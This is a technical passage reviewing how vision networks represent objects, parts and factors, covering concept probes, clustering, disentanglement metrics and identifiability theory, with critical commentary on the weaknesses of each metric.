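Fong and Vedaldi repeated the comparison on AlexNets trained without human labels, for example by tracking moving things in video or predicting the sounds that go with a scene. Combining filters improved scores five- to sixfold in these self-supervised networks and two- to fourfold in supervised ones. They conclude that self-supervised networks spread concepts over more filters. That may be right, but the same gain also produces a larger ratio when the starting score is low. For example, a fivefold rise from 0.02 to 0.10 is a much smaller improvement than a threefold rise from 0.10 to 0.30.

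### Filters that serve several concepts

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts each filter was the best match for. About 15 per cent of first-layer filters were the best match for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and for at least 30 in classification. Deeper layers had several such filters too.

Some of this sharing is unavoidable. The version of AlexNet tested has 64 filters in its first layer, and each of the 682 concepts must have a best match among them, so the average is 10.7 concepts per filter whatever the filters represent. A concept's best match may also be a poor one. But the concepts were spread very unevenly, and in most layers many filters were not the best match for any concept.

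Filter 66 in the fifth layer matches the labels "sheep", "horse" and "cow", and in the pictures where it matches them best, it picks out the animals' torsos. It may therefore represent only one thing, the torsos of farm animals, even though the labels suggest a unit shared between three concepts. A torso makes up much of a sheep's outline, so a filter for farm animals' torsos would score well on all three labels. The label "sheep" is too narrow for such a filter, and Broden's "torso" label also covers people and dogs.

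This evidence alone is therefore not enough to count the filter as mixed, and "farm animal's torso" is the simpler description. If that description is right, the filter should also respond to pictures of a goat's torso, but only weakly to pictures of a sheep's head or a woollen rug. The filter that responded to car wheels, cow legs and cat paws is harder to explain this way, because no everyday word covers all three.

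### Which concepts have similar weights

Each concept's weights form a vector, so Fong and Vedaldi compared concepts by the cosine similarity of their vectors. This is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The table lists the concepts nearest to "wheel".

| Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|
| Bicycle (0.86) | Headlight (0.66) |
| Motorbike (0.66) | Car (0.53) |
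| Carriage (0.54) | Bicycle (0.52) |
| Wheelchair (0.53) | Road (0.51) |
| Water wheel (0.48) | Licence plate (0.49) |

The segmentation column contains only wheels and things that have wheels. Wheels fill much of a bicycle's outline, so it makes sense that the same filters help to find both wheels and bicycles. The classification column includes roads and licence plates, which don't look like wheels but often appear in the same pictures. A classification probe can score well on "wheel" partly by detecting these other things, so its success is weaker evidence that the layer represents the part itself.

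Adding and subtracting the vectors gives less convincing results. "Person" minus "torso" is closest to "foot" and "hand", which is plausible, but the similarities are only 0.12 and 0.10.

### Clusters instead of a single vector

Net2Vec gives "wheel" one vector, even if wheels seen from the side and at an angle produce quite different activations. An earlier method, from *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), doesn't have this restriction. It grouped VGG-16's activations for one kind of vehicle at a time, without using part labels.

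One method treats the activations of all the filters in a layer at each position in a picture as one vector and scales it to length one. It then groups the vectors with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. Each cluster serves as a part detector, scoring a new vector by how close it is to the cluster's centre. Because all the vectors have the same length, this ranks them in the same order as how far they extend along the direction from zero to that centre. Each cluster therefore defines a direction, found without labels.

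For each labelled point on a car, Wang and colleagues compared the best cluster with the best single filter and with a linear classifier, which, unlike the clusters, was trained on the labels. The table gives average precision in per cent.

| Point on the car | Best filter | Best cluster | Classifier trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 86 | 92 | 97 |
| Windscreen | 44 | 51 | 65 |
| Rear window | 30 | 27 | 37 |
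| Headlight | 38 | 41 | 76 |
| Rear light | 19 | 36 | 45 |
| Front | 33 | 46 | 57 |
| Side | 13 | 18 | 30 |
| Mean | 38 | 45 | 58 |

No cluster isolates headlights, but a weighted sum of the layer's units finds them fairly well, so the layer contains information about headlights that clustering misses. The wheel scores are much higher than the 39.4 that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues got for car wheels with a whole set of AlexNet filters, but the tests differ. Wang and colleagues counted a detection as correct if it fell within about 56 pixels of the labelled point, in images whose shorter side was 224 pixels.

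Wang and colleagues then labelled the vehicles more densely, with 35 parts for cars alone, and found that parts and clusters correspond many-to-many. Most clusters matched one, two or three parts, usually ones that look alike, such as the side window and the front window. Others matched the background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes. There were at least four times as many clusters as parts, and several clusters often covered different pieces of one part. The labels probably made matching easier, because they defined each part to have a single appearance, often from a particular viewpoint. A label that covers wheels from every angle would have been harder to match.

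Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, used labels to train a separate Net2Vec-style vector on each picture, then clustered the vectors. The method could give "wheel" one cluster for side views and another for angled views, but they tested it on whole objects. In two object detectors, the vectors for "car" formed separate clusters for near, middle-distance and distant cars. In four classifiers, they found only the near and middle-distance clusters. Vectors for "truck" overlapped with those for "car" and "bus", partly because "truck" covers everything from vans to articulated lorries.

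The vector for a single picture is weak evidence on its own. In the vision transformer tested, each vector has 768 weights but only 196 patches to fit, so some vector can reproduce almost any patch-level outline, meaningful or not. Similarity between vectors from different pictures is stronger evidence, but it may come from the background, because each vector separates an object from one particular scene. For example, pictures of people formed clusters for surfing and skiing.

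Mikriukov and colleagues also tested the cluster averages on other pictures. The averages did about as well as Net2Vec's single vector or slightly better, while the best single filter did worst. However, the comparison favored the cluster averages because it used the best-matching cluster.

### Parts in recent transformers

Much recent work on parts uses DINOv2 and DINOv3, vision transformers from Meta that learn from unlabelled images. In the usual linear test, researchers freeze the network and learn a weighted sum of each patch's units for every label. This resembles Net2Vec without the cut-offs, but the standard labels are for whole objects and scene regions rather than parts.

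*DINOv3* (2025) reports a mean IoU of 49.5 per cent for DINOv2 on ADE20K, a set of labelled indoor and outdoor scenes. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) reports 54.8 per cent for a large DINOv3 model and 42.7 per cent for SigLIP 2, which is trained to match pictures with text. These scores show that single directions can locate many kinds of object, but a network could score well without separating a wheel from the rest of the car.

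The evidence on parts comes mostly from methods that group patches without part labels. *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (2025) compared three networks on PartImageNet, a dataset with outlined parts. It used normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the groups are unrelated to the labelled parts and 100 when they match them exactly. DINOv2 scored 55.1, CLIP (trained on pictures with captions) 33.2, and SAM (trained to outline objects) 17.2. But CLIP nearly tied with DINOv2 on a second measure of agreement.

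Patches limit how precisely any of these methods can outline a part. In *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that 21.9 per cent of 26,459 patches on labelled objects contained more than one part. DINOv2's patch vectors also matched any single part less clearly near the boundary between two parts. They therefore averaged the vectors over regions bounded by visible edges before clustering them. This method scored 65.5 on bird photographs sorted into 16 groups, compared with 56.9 for an earlier method that clusters single patches. On faces sorted into four groups, it scored 45.1, compared with 1.4 for the earlier method. A poor result from clustering patches may therefore reflect the grouping method more than the network.

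*Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) calls for the same caution. It trained a small model to divide DINOv2's patches into objects and then into parts, using only the objective of reconstructing the patch vectors. The model's regions matched only 2.2 per cent of labelled parts with an IoU of at least 0.5. But reconstruction does not specifically reward dividing a chair into back, seat and legs, and a probe trained on part labels could still find parts that this model missed.

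*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) separates parts from the ways in which they vary. Its model assigns each position to one of 1,024 learned groups, with at most 16 groups per picture. It then describes how each region differs from its group's typical vector, which can distinguish types of wheel, for example. A small transformer learned to predict DINOv2's summary of the whole picture from this description alone. A linear classifier reached 83.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with the predicted summaries, against 83.4 per cent with the originals. Part-like groups and their variations can therefore preserve nearly all the information needed to classify a picture, although DINOv2 need not organise that information this way internally.

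### What a probe finds and what the network uses

The main objection to probes is that they may find information the network doesn't use. Even if a weighted sum of filters tracks wheels, later layers might ignore it. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) gives an example from models that answer questions about pictures. Linear probes could recover the tested properties of diagrams from the vision encoder, and the information was still present in the language model, yet the models made wrong predictions.

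Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, show that networks can solve the same task in very different ways internally. They applied a model's own final readout to each patch and checked whether patches on the object scored higher for the correct class than patches in the background. This held for 98.4 per cent of pictures in a standard ViT-B/16 classifier but only 2 per cent in CLIP-B/16, where the background usually scored higher. They also proved that a toy transformer can apply the same optimal classification rule with either pattern. A trained probe could locate the object in both cases by reversing the sign of its weights, so its success wouldn't reveal which solution the network had learned.

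A control task trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, such as wheel outlines moved to random places. If the probe does nearly as well on these, it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. This check would be especially useful for vectors trained on a single picture. Another safeguard is to restrict the probe to a few units, as Fong and Vedaldi did. A probe that finds a part using 8 filters is less able to construct an answer from weak signals spread across many filters than one that uses 256. Both methods help show that the information is readily available in the activations, but not that later layers use it.

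Fong and Vedaldi compared each filter's weight, with negative weights set to zero, with the filter's own IoU for the concept. The two were significantly correlated for 82.47 per cent of concepts in the fifth layer, up from 47.33 per cent in the first, so the probes tend to rely on filters that match the concept on their own. With 256 filters, however, a correlation of only about 0.16 is significant at their threshold. The weights and IoUs also both come from comparing activations with labels, without using the network's output, so testing whether the network uses a direction requires changing the activations.

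A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the information may still be present. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) studied vision encoders that had been trained further as part of a vision-language model. In two such models, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, linear probes decoded object identity less well from the encoder after this training, but could decode it again from the language model's layers. The encoder must have passed on the information in a form that linear probes could not easily decode.

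A probe's results also depend on how it pools patches. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) compares averaging all patches with a readout that first learns which patches to emphasise, and concludes that apparent insensitivity to spatial detail depends on the readout. Net2Vec's classification probes average over every position, so a wheel that covers 1 per cent of a picture contributes about 1 per cent of the average.

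## Experiments where the factors are known in advance

A probe for "wheel" can succeed partly by finding roads and licence plates, because photographs with wheels usually contain those too. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating their own pictures. A program that draws cars can set the wheel size and body colour independently for every picture, so small wheels appear on red cars as often as on blue ones. Researchers also know the true value of every factor, and they can change one factor while keeping the rest of the scene fixed.

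Most of these experiments use small models trained from scratch on the drawn pictures. These models are good for testing measures of alignment, but they differ a lot from a classifier trained on photographs.

### Models that learn factors without labels

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns a picture into a short list of numbers, called latents, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from them. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each latent, and the decoder works from a random draw. Training maximises

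E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where x is the picture and z is the list of latents. The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the picture well. In the second term, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the encoder's output for this picture, q(z|x), is from a fixed distribution p(z), which usually gives every latent a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A latent that is the same for all pictures can match p(z) exactly and cost nothing, whereas a latent that carries precise information has a cost.

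*β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) introduced an adjustable setting, β, which equals 1 in an ordinary VAE. Values above 1 increase the penalty for storing information in the latents. According to *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), this limits how much the latents can carry and encourages the model to keep different factors in different latents. It does not guarantee that the factors will separate. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can separate the factors without labels unless it makes assumptions about both the model and the data.

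### Three scores from one matrix

At first, researchers mostly judged these models by eye. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) replaced this with three scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness.

All three start with a predictor trained to recover each factor from the latents, either a lasso (a linear regression with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero) or a random forest (a large collection of decision trees). Both show how much each latent contributes to predicting each factor, and these contributions form an importance matrix. Suppose a model has three latents, and the drawing program varies two factors, the size of a car's wheels and the width of its door.

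| | Wheel | Door |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Latent 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Latent 3 | 0 | 1 |

The disentanglement score of a latent should be 1 if all its importance is for one factor and 0 if its importance is spread equally over all of them. To get such a score, divide the latent's row by its total, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1. The entropy of the shares, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, is 0 when one share is 1. It is largest when all M shares are equal, and its value is then log M. Dividing the entropy by log M and subtracting the result from 1 gives the score:

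D = 1 − (−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log M

The score for the whole model is an average over latents, weighted by each latent's total importance, so a latent that has no importance doesn't affect the score. In the table, every latent has all its importance in one column, so disentanglement is 1.

Completeness applies the same formula to the columns and divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of latents. The shares for the wheel are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and their entropy is log 2, so the wheel's completeness is 1 − log 2 / log 3, or about 0.37. The door's completeness is 1, and the average over both factors is 0.68.

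Suppose that latent 1 is equally important for both factors and the other two latents carry no information about them. Its shares are 1/2 and 1/2, so disentanglement is 1 − log 2 / log 2 = 0. But each factor depends on only one latent, so completeness is 1. Low disentanglement is thus a sign of shared units, while low completeness is a sign of distributed coding, like the 34 filters for cow heads in AlexNet.

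The predictor's error measures informativeness. In the review *Measuring Disentanglement* (2022), Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues convert this error into a score of 1 − 6 × the mean squared error, for factors scaled from 0 to 1. They chose 6 because two unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so random guessing scores 0.

Disentanglement and completeness scores mean little without informativeness. When Carbonneau and colleagues tested latents that were pure noise, both scores still came out above 0.3 with the lasso. The lasso found a few chance correlations and set other weights to zero, and the resulting sparse matrix raised both scores. A disentanglement score of 0.3 may therefore be no better than chance.

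The entropy formula can also give a low score when most people would probably say that each latent has a clear main factor. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) gives an example with 11 factors and 11 latents. Each latent has 80 per cent of its importance for one factor and 2 per cent for each of the other ten, but the disentanglement score is only 0.6.

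### One representation, many scores

The mutual information gap, another common measure, needs no predictor. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing a latent reduces uncertainty about a factor. For each factor, the measure subtracts the second-highest mutual information among the latents from the highest, then divides by the factor's entropy, which is the total uncertainty about it. If wheels are large or small with equal probability, their size has an entropy of 1 bit. If one latent reveals the size completely and the next best provides 0.2 bits, the gap is 0.8.

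The gap measures completeness, so it can be high even when one latent encodes several factors. Suppose the door is also either wide or narrow, and one latent has four values, one for each combination of wheel and door. If the other latents carry no information about either factor, the gap is a perfect 1 for both.

The modularity score uses mutual information to measure disentanglement instead. For one latent, it is

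1 − Σ Iᵢ² / (I*² (M − 1))

where I* is the latent's mutual information with its best-matching factor and the sum runs over all the other factors. The four-valued latent scores 0, as it should. With more factors, however, the score becomes generous, because all the factors that a latent has nothing to do with count in its favour.

Carbonneau and colleagues built an artificial code that shows how much the scores from such measures can differ. Every latent was an equal blend of two factors, and every factor went into two latents. With eight factors and eight latents, the formulas give a mutual information gap of 0, a disentanglement of 0.67 and a modularity score of 0.86. This kind of code scored a perfect 1 on the measure introduced with the β-VAE. That measure uses pairs of pictures that share one factor, which a classifier must identify from the differences between their latents. Any distinctive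 pattern of differences is enough, so the blending did not lower the score.

They also tested the measures on three codes that spread each factor over several latents. The first coded each of four angles by its sine and cosine, the second had two identical copies of each of four factors, and the third had four copies of each of two factors. Each code had eight latents, and no latent carried more than one factor.

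| Measure | Sine and cosine | Two copies | Four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement (forest) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Disentanglement (lasso) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Modularity score | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Completeness (forest) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Completeness (lasso) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mutual information gap | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The random forest comes close to the completeness that the formula gives for equal splits, which is 0.67 for two latents out of eight and 0.33 for four. The lasso gives perfect completeness in every case. With identical copies, it keeps only one. With an angle, it can use the sine but gets almost nothing from the cosine, because over a full circle an angle has almost no linear correlation with its cosine. The gap is 0 in every case, so it doesn't show whether there are two copies or four.

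A trained model that produced the sine and cosine code would be a complete failure as measured by the gap but perfect as measured by the modularity score. Carbonneau and colleagues also found disagreements in practice when they trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of settings on each of two standard datasets and ranked the models with each measure. Many pairs of measures agreed only weakly, and some tended to rank the models in opposite orders.

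They recommend the random forest version of Eastwood and Williams's scores and consider disentanglement more important than completeness. That seems right for parts, because a part such as a wheel can vary in many ways, and there is no reason to expect one number to describe it.

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, kept mutual information but replaced the gap with the best latent's share of the total over all latents. After rescaling, this gives a completeness of 0.43 for a factor with two equal copies among eight latents, and 0.14 for a factor with four. They also trained an autoencoder in which each latent can take only a few values. On drawn pictures of simple 3D shapes, its disentanglement was 0.99, but its completeness was only 0.53, below the 0.62 of β-TCVAE, a relative of the β-VAE. Nearly every latent carried a single factor, but many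 factors were spread over several latents, so a model can have distributed coding with almost no shared units.

None of these scores can detect a factor that lies along a direction between the latents. Suppose two latents match two factors exactly. Rotating them by 45 degrees, as in the rotation test on AlexNet, makes each new latent depend equally on both factors, so disentanglement and completeness both fall from 1 to 0. Two directions still isolate the factors perfectly, so a low score may mean only that the factors don't line up with single latents.

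### Factors within factors

Real objects often have parts within parts, as a car has wheels and a wheel has spokes, but the usual test images have a flat list of independent factors. *Boxhead* (Chen, Dittadi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset whose factors have two levels. Each image shows a cube in a simple room, with a large coloured square on the cube and four smaller squares inside that square. The ten factors are the colours of the wall, floor and cube, the viewing angle, the cube's size, the overall colour of the large square, and the colour of each small square.

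The program picks each small square's colour at random around the large square's colour. In the tightest of three versions, the small square's colour stays within 0.1 of the large square's on a scale from 0 to 1, and in the loosest it varies with a standard deviation of 0.2.

Chen and colleagues trained 480 models, all with 12 latents. Half were β-VAEs or β-TCVAEs, which have a single layer of latents. The rest were ladder models, which have four latents at each of three depths in the network. The deepest group starts training first and the others join later, so the deepest latents tend to capture whatever affects the most pixels.

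The ladder models generally had higher disentanglement for both large-scale and small-scale factors. All the models found the small squares harder to separate when their colours were more closely tied to the large square's colour. Raising β hurt the single-layer models more than the ladder models. A higher β penalises encoding information more heavily, and encoding a small square's colour brings little benefit because getting it wrong affects few pixels. AlexNet also had worse filters for small parts, although it was not trained to reconstruct images.

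However, Chen and colleagues scored the large-scale and small-scale factors separately, and their large-scale factors did not include the overall colour of the large square. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the models separated a whole from its pieces, for example by representing the large square's colour separately from the colours of the small squares.

*Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (Dang-Nhu, 2021) directly scores the levels of a hierarchy in models that represent a scene in slots, which are groups of latents each meant to describe one object. The decoder draws each slot's part of the picture and combines the results.

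The method starts with an importance matrix that has a row for every latent in every slot and a column for every property of every object. Summing the entries for each pair of slot and object gives a smaller matrix of slots against objects. Summing over all slots and objects instead gives a matrix of latent positions against properties. Eastwood and Williams's formulas then produce an object-level score from the first smaller matrix and a property-level score from the second. A slot-based model that put a car and a lorry in separate slots but mixed size and colour within each slot would get a high object-level score and a low property-level score.

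Slot order is arbitrary, so a car may be in slot 2 for one picture and slot 5 for the next. Dang-Nhu therefore alternates between fitting the predictor and reordering each picture's slots to reduce the predictor's error.

The table gives disentanglement (in per cent) and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) for several models. ARI is a common measure of how well a model's grouping of pixels matches the true objects.

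| Model | Pictures | Object level | Property level | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENESIS | Flat shapes | 90 | 72 | 85 |
| GENESIS, no penalty on latents | Flat shapes | 64 | 65 | 96 |
| MONet | Flat shapes | 52 | 39 | 95 |
| IODINE | Flat shapes | 70 | 37 | 80 |
| GENESIS | 3D scenes | 50 | 47 | 91 |

A model can outline objects well without keeping the information about each one separate. Without the penalty on its latents, GENESIS outlined the objects better but mixed up information about them more. On the 3D scenes, its outlines were also good, but its object-level score was about what it would be if each object were split evenly between two or three slots. These results are a reason for caution with every test that compares outlines, including IoU, because a map can cover exactly the right region while the numbers behind it also depend on the neighbouring object.

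GENESIS also divides each slot in two, with some latents for the object's outline and others for its appearance. Dang-Nhu found that position and orientation were entirely in the outline latents. Shape and colour were spread over both groups, with 40 per cent of their importance in the outline latents, probably because shape is visible in both an object's outline and its appearance. One factor can therefore need several latents because it affects the picture in more than one way.

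Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues also used slots, but on photographs, where nobody has set the factors. They trained two versions of a model that divides DINOv2's patches into objects and parts. The top-down version finds seven objects and then four parts in each, while the bottom-up version finds 32 parts and groups them into seven objects. Each version matched about 2 per cent of labelled parts at an IoU of 0.5. Among the matched parts that could be checked, 96 per cent belonged to the right object in the top-down version and 98 per cent in the bottom-up version, but these were under 1 per cent of all labelled parts.

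These low figures are partly due to the set-up. The patches form a 16-by-16 grid, which is too coarse for many parts, and four slots per object can't cover all the parts annotators label on a bicycle. At a more lenient IoU threshold of 0.25, both versions matched about 10 per cent of parts.

Reconstruction doesn't specify what counts as an object or a part, so the number of slots the researcher allows has a large effect. When Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues gave an ordinary one-level model 35 slots instead of seven, its score for grouping the pixels of whole objects fell by about half, from 39.9 to 20.3 on a variant of the ARI. On another dataset, however, its best overlap with labelled objects rose from 18.2 to 23.1 per cent.

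Slots that don't match labelled parts can still be useful. A language model that received only the top-down part slots answered 48.6 per cent of questions about pictures correctly, compared with 47.5 per cent with seven ordinary slots. It did best, at 49.3 per cent, with DINOv2's original patches instead of slots.

### Counting dimensions in a trained network

The same approach can be used on networks not trained to separate factors. In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) pass the activations of one layer through a second network that rearranges them into one group per concept, plus a residual group for everything else. The second network is invertible, so the original activations can be recovered exactly from the groups.

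The training data are pairs of pictures that share a concept, such as two digits of the same colour. For a colour pair, training makes the two pictures' colour groups similar and their other groups unrelated. It also pushes each group towards a standard normal distribution, independent of the other groups. If no suitable pairs exist, a user can supply two sketches, for example one with round lines and one with angular lines. A style-transfer program then redraws the training pictures in both styles.

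Before training, Esser and colleagues decide how many dimensions each group gets. They measure how strongly each unit's activations correlate across the pairs for a concept and combine the correlations into a score s. If the layer responds to colour, pictures of the same colour should have similar activations, so s should be high. Each group's share of the dimensions is proportional to eˢ, and the residual gets the highest possible score.

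They tried this on coloured handwritten digits, with two networks that each had a 64-unit layer.

| Network | Digit | Colour | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 12 | 19 | 33 |
| Digit classifier | 22 | 11 | 31 |

The estimates shift in the expected direction, since the autoencoder has to reproduce the colour and the classifier doesn't need it. But an estimate of 11 dimensions for colour doesn't mean that the classifier uses 11 dimensions to store it. The published formula adds up the correlations over all 64 units, and it could only produce these numbers if the correlations were about 0.98 for both digit and colour, which is impossible for two unrelated concepts. Esser and colleagues probably used the average correlation instead. In that case, a concept that has no effect on the layer still gets 1/e, or 37 per cent, as many dimensions as the residual. Colour gets roughly that many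 here, so the numbers are best read as a ranking of concepts.

A better test of whether the classifier ignores colour is to change one group, convert the groups back to activations, and run the rest of the classifier on them. Changing the digit group often changed the predicted digit, while changing the colour group hardly affected it. In the same test on a ResNet-50 that classified animal faces, the output depended on how round the shapes were but not on how grey the picture was.

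The rearrangement is nonlinear, so it can separate concepts that are thoroughly tangled in the original layer. A clean colour group after the rearrangement therefore doesn't show that the original layer had a colour direction.

### Do scene properties occupy separate directions?

In *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* (eLife), Lindsey and Issa measure the original activations directly. They started with 100 scenes, each an object pasted onto a natural background. For every scene, they made ten versions with different object poses and ten each with different backgrounds, lighting and camera viewpoints, for a total of 4,000 pictures.

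Changing only the pose moves the network's activations around, and the amount of movement is the variance due to pose. Lindsey and Issa find the subspace that contains most of the variance due to the other properties and measure how much of the pose variance falls inside it. Factorization is the share that falls outside:

factorization = 1 − (variance inside the others' subspace) / (total variance due to the property)

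If the pose variance is 10 and 2 of it lies in the subspace for the other properties, factorization is 0.8. When two properties each have a single direction, factorization is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the directions. This equals 1 at a right angle, 0.75 at 60 degrees and 0 when the directions coincide. Unlike the scores for autoencoders, factorization doesn't change when someone rotates the layer.

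They also measure invariance, which is high when changing a property barely affects the activations. A network can stop pose from interfering with recognition by discarding it or by keeping it in separate directions, but only the second leaves pose available for other uses.

Lindsey and Issa compared many trained networks, including AlexNet, ResNets and several self-supervised models, with an untrained ResNet-50. In the final layers, the trained networks consistently had higher factorization for all four properties. Invariance typically rose for background and lighting but fell for pose and viewpoint. So training made these networks more sensitive to pose while separating its effects from those of other properties. Across 12 datasets from monkeys and humans, networks with higher factorization also tended to predict brain activity and behaviour better, though this is only a correlation.

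This is the strongest evidence so far that ordinary trained networks keep some factors apart, but it has limits. Factorization tends to be higher when activations vary in more dimensions, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. This could account for some of the increase over the untrained network. The experiments varied "viewpoint" by cropping the picture and "lighting" by changing its brightness, contrast and colours, which are simpler changes than moving a real camera or lamp. Factorization can also be equally high whether each unit responds to one property or all four, so the scores don't show how the properties are distributed across units. Lindsey and Issa also didn't vary the parts of an object, so a network could score well without separating a wheel from a door.

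### Photographs have no agreed list of factors

The scores for autoencoders assume that the factors vary independently, which is rarely true of photographs. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit, whose colour and type are different factors even though bananas are usually yellow. A unit that responds to bananas therefore carries information about colour, which lowers its disentanglement score even if it doesn't respond to colour itself.

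Correlations between factors also affect what a model learns. Esser and colleagues found a direction for beards in a model of celebrity photographs, and moving along it sometimes also changed the person's apparent gender. They attribute this to the strong correlation between beards and gender in the photographs. An experimenter using drawn faces could give half the women beards and test whether a model can separate the two factors, but this would not show how a model trained on real faces represents a beard.

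Lindsey and Issa partly avoided this problem by using video. In one set of clips, a camera moves through a city, so the frames differ mostly in viewpoint. In another, objects move in front of a fairly still camera, so the frames differ mostly in pose. Models with more factorization by this measure also tended to predict brain activity better, so that result doesn't depend on pasted objects. But a moving camera also brings new things into view, and the method works only for properties that change over time.

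Even in a perfectly controlled experiment, someone has to choose the factors. Carbonneau and colleagues took a perfect code for eight factors and scored it as if they knew only some of them. Several scores fell, including modularity, although the code was the same. Photographs will always contain factors that nobody has listed.

Two different lists of factors can also describe the same pictures completely. As Sepliarskaia and colleagues point out, a rectangle's length and width describe it fully, but so do its width and diagonal. A wheel's spokes can be described by their number or by the gap between them at the rim. Suppose a network has one latent for the wheel's diameter and another for the number of spokes. Disentanglement and completeness are both 1 if the listed factors are diameter and number. Both scores fall if the gap replaces the number in the list, because the gap depends on both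 latents and the diameter latent now helps to predict both factors.

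## What theory says can be recovered

If two lists of factors can describe the same pictures, a model that learns only from pictures may have no way to find the list people would choose. Locatello and colleagues proved that even when the true factors are independent of each other, infinitely many mixtures of them fit the pictures equally well.

### Why pictures alone are not enough

The proof mixes independent factors into new ones in a way that can't be detected from the pictures. Suppose a drawing program picks a car's wheel size and body colour independently, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Converting each number to the matching point on a bell curve (a standard normal distribution) turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.9 into 1.28. Plotted against each other, two independent numbers with this distribution form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation. Rotating the cloud by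 45 degrees and converting the new coordinates back to numbers between 0 and 1 gives two numbers that are again independent and evenly spread, but each now depends on both wheel size and colour.

For example, the remix gives a car with wheel size 0.9 and colour 0.5 the new values 0.82 and 0.82. Reducing the wheel size to 0.1 while keeping the colour the same changes both new values to 0.18. The remix is reversible, so a decoder that first undoes it draws exactly the same cars as before. A model with one latent for wheel size and one for colour therefore produces the same pictures, equally often, as a model whose two latents each mix wheel size and colour. No method that learns from the pictures alone can determine which model is right.

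The same steps work for any independent factors with continuous distributions. The theorem doesn't cover correlated factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for them. The theorem also doesn't rule out success in practice, because real scenes have structure that a well-chosen model might use.

Experiments by Locatello and colleagues suggest that the usual methods don't reliably disentangle factors without labels. The team trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets, with 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the regularization strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to pick out the good models without labels. A high disentanglement score for one β-VAE may therefore be partly due to a lucky seed.

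### Pairs of pictures that share factors

Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) restored the guarantee in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* by training on pairs of pictures. The two pictures in a pair share some factors and differ in others, but the training data has no labels showing which.

If two cars have the same colour but different wheel sizes, only one of the true factors differs between them, whereas both of the remixed factors do. A model that must keep one latent fixed in every pair therefore can't use the remixed factors.

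The theorem assumes independent, continuous factors, unlimited data, and pictures that in principle determine every factor. The number of factors that change must be known and the same in every pair. The set of shared factors must also vary enough across pairs that, for each factor, there are two pairs whose shared sets have only that factor in common. If wheel size and door width always changed together, this condition would fail, and a model could mix the two. If all the assumptions hold, every model that reproduces the pairs has one latent per factor, though perhaps in a different order or on a stretched scale.

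The practical method, which is looser, compares the encoder's outputs for each pair latent by latent, treats the latents that differ least as shared, and averages their two outputs. Locatello and colleagues trained over 15,000 models on five datasets, one of which showed a real robot arm, and found that pairs were enough to learn disentangled representations reliably. Neighbouring video frames could supply such pairs if only a few factors change between them. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses other kinds of supervision, such as labels for only some factors, pairs known to match in a given factor, and pairs ranked by a factor.

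These guarantees apply to single properties, such as wheel size. A wheel has several properties, so a theory of parts has to cover groups of latents.

### Objects as blocks of variables

Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues proved in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023) that a model can recover one slot of latents per object from single unlabelled images. They got around the impossibility theorem by restricting how latents generate an image. Their compositionality condition requires each pixel to depend on at most one slot, and their irreducibility condition requires the different regions of an object to share information.

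The measure of shared information counts the independent ways in which the latents can change a group of pixels (the rank of a matrix of derivatives). Suppose a slot holds only a car's horizontal and vertical position. Each half of the car can change in two ways, but the whole car can change in only two ways, because the halves move together. Since 2 is less than 2 + 2, the halves share information and the car is a single object. If the slot held the positions of two balls that move separately, the count would be 2 for each ball and 4 for both, so the slot would contain two objects.

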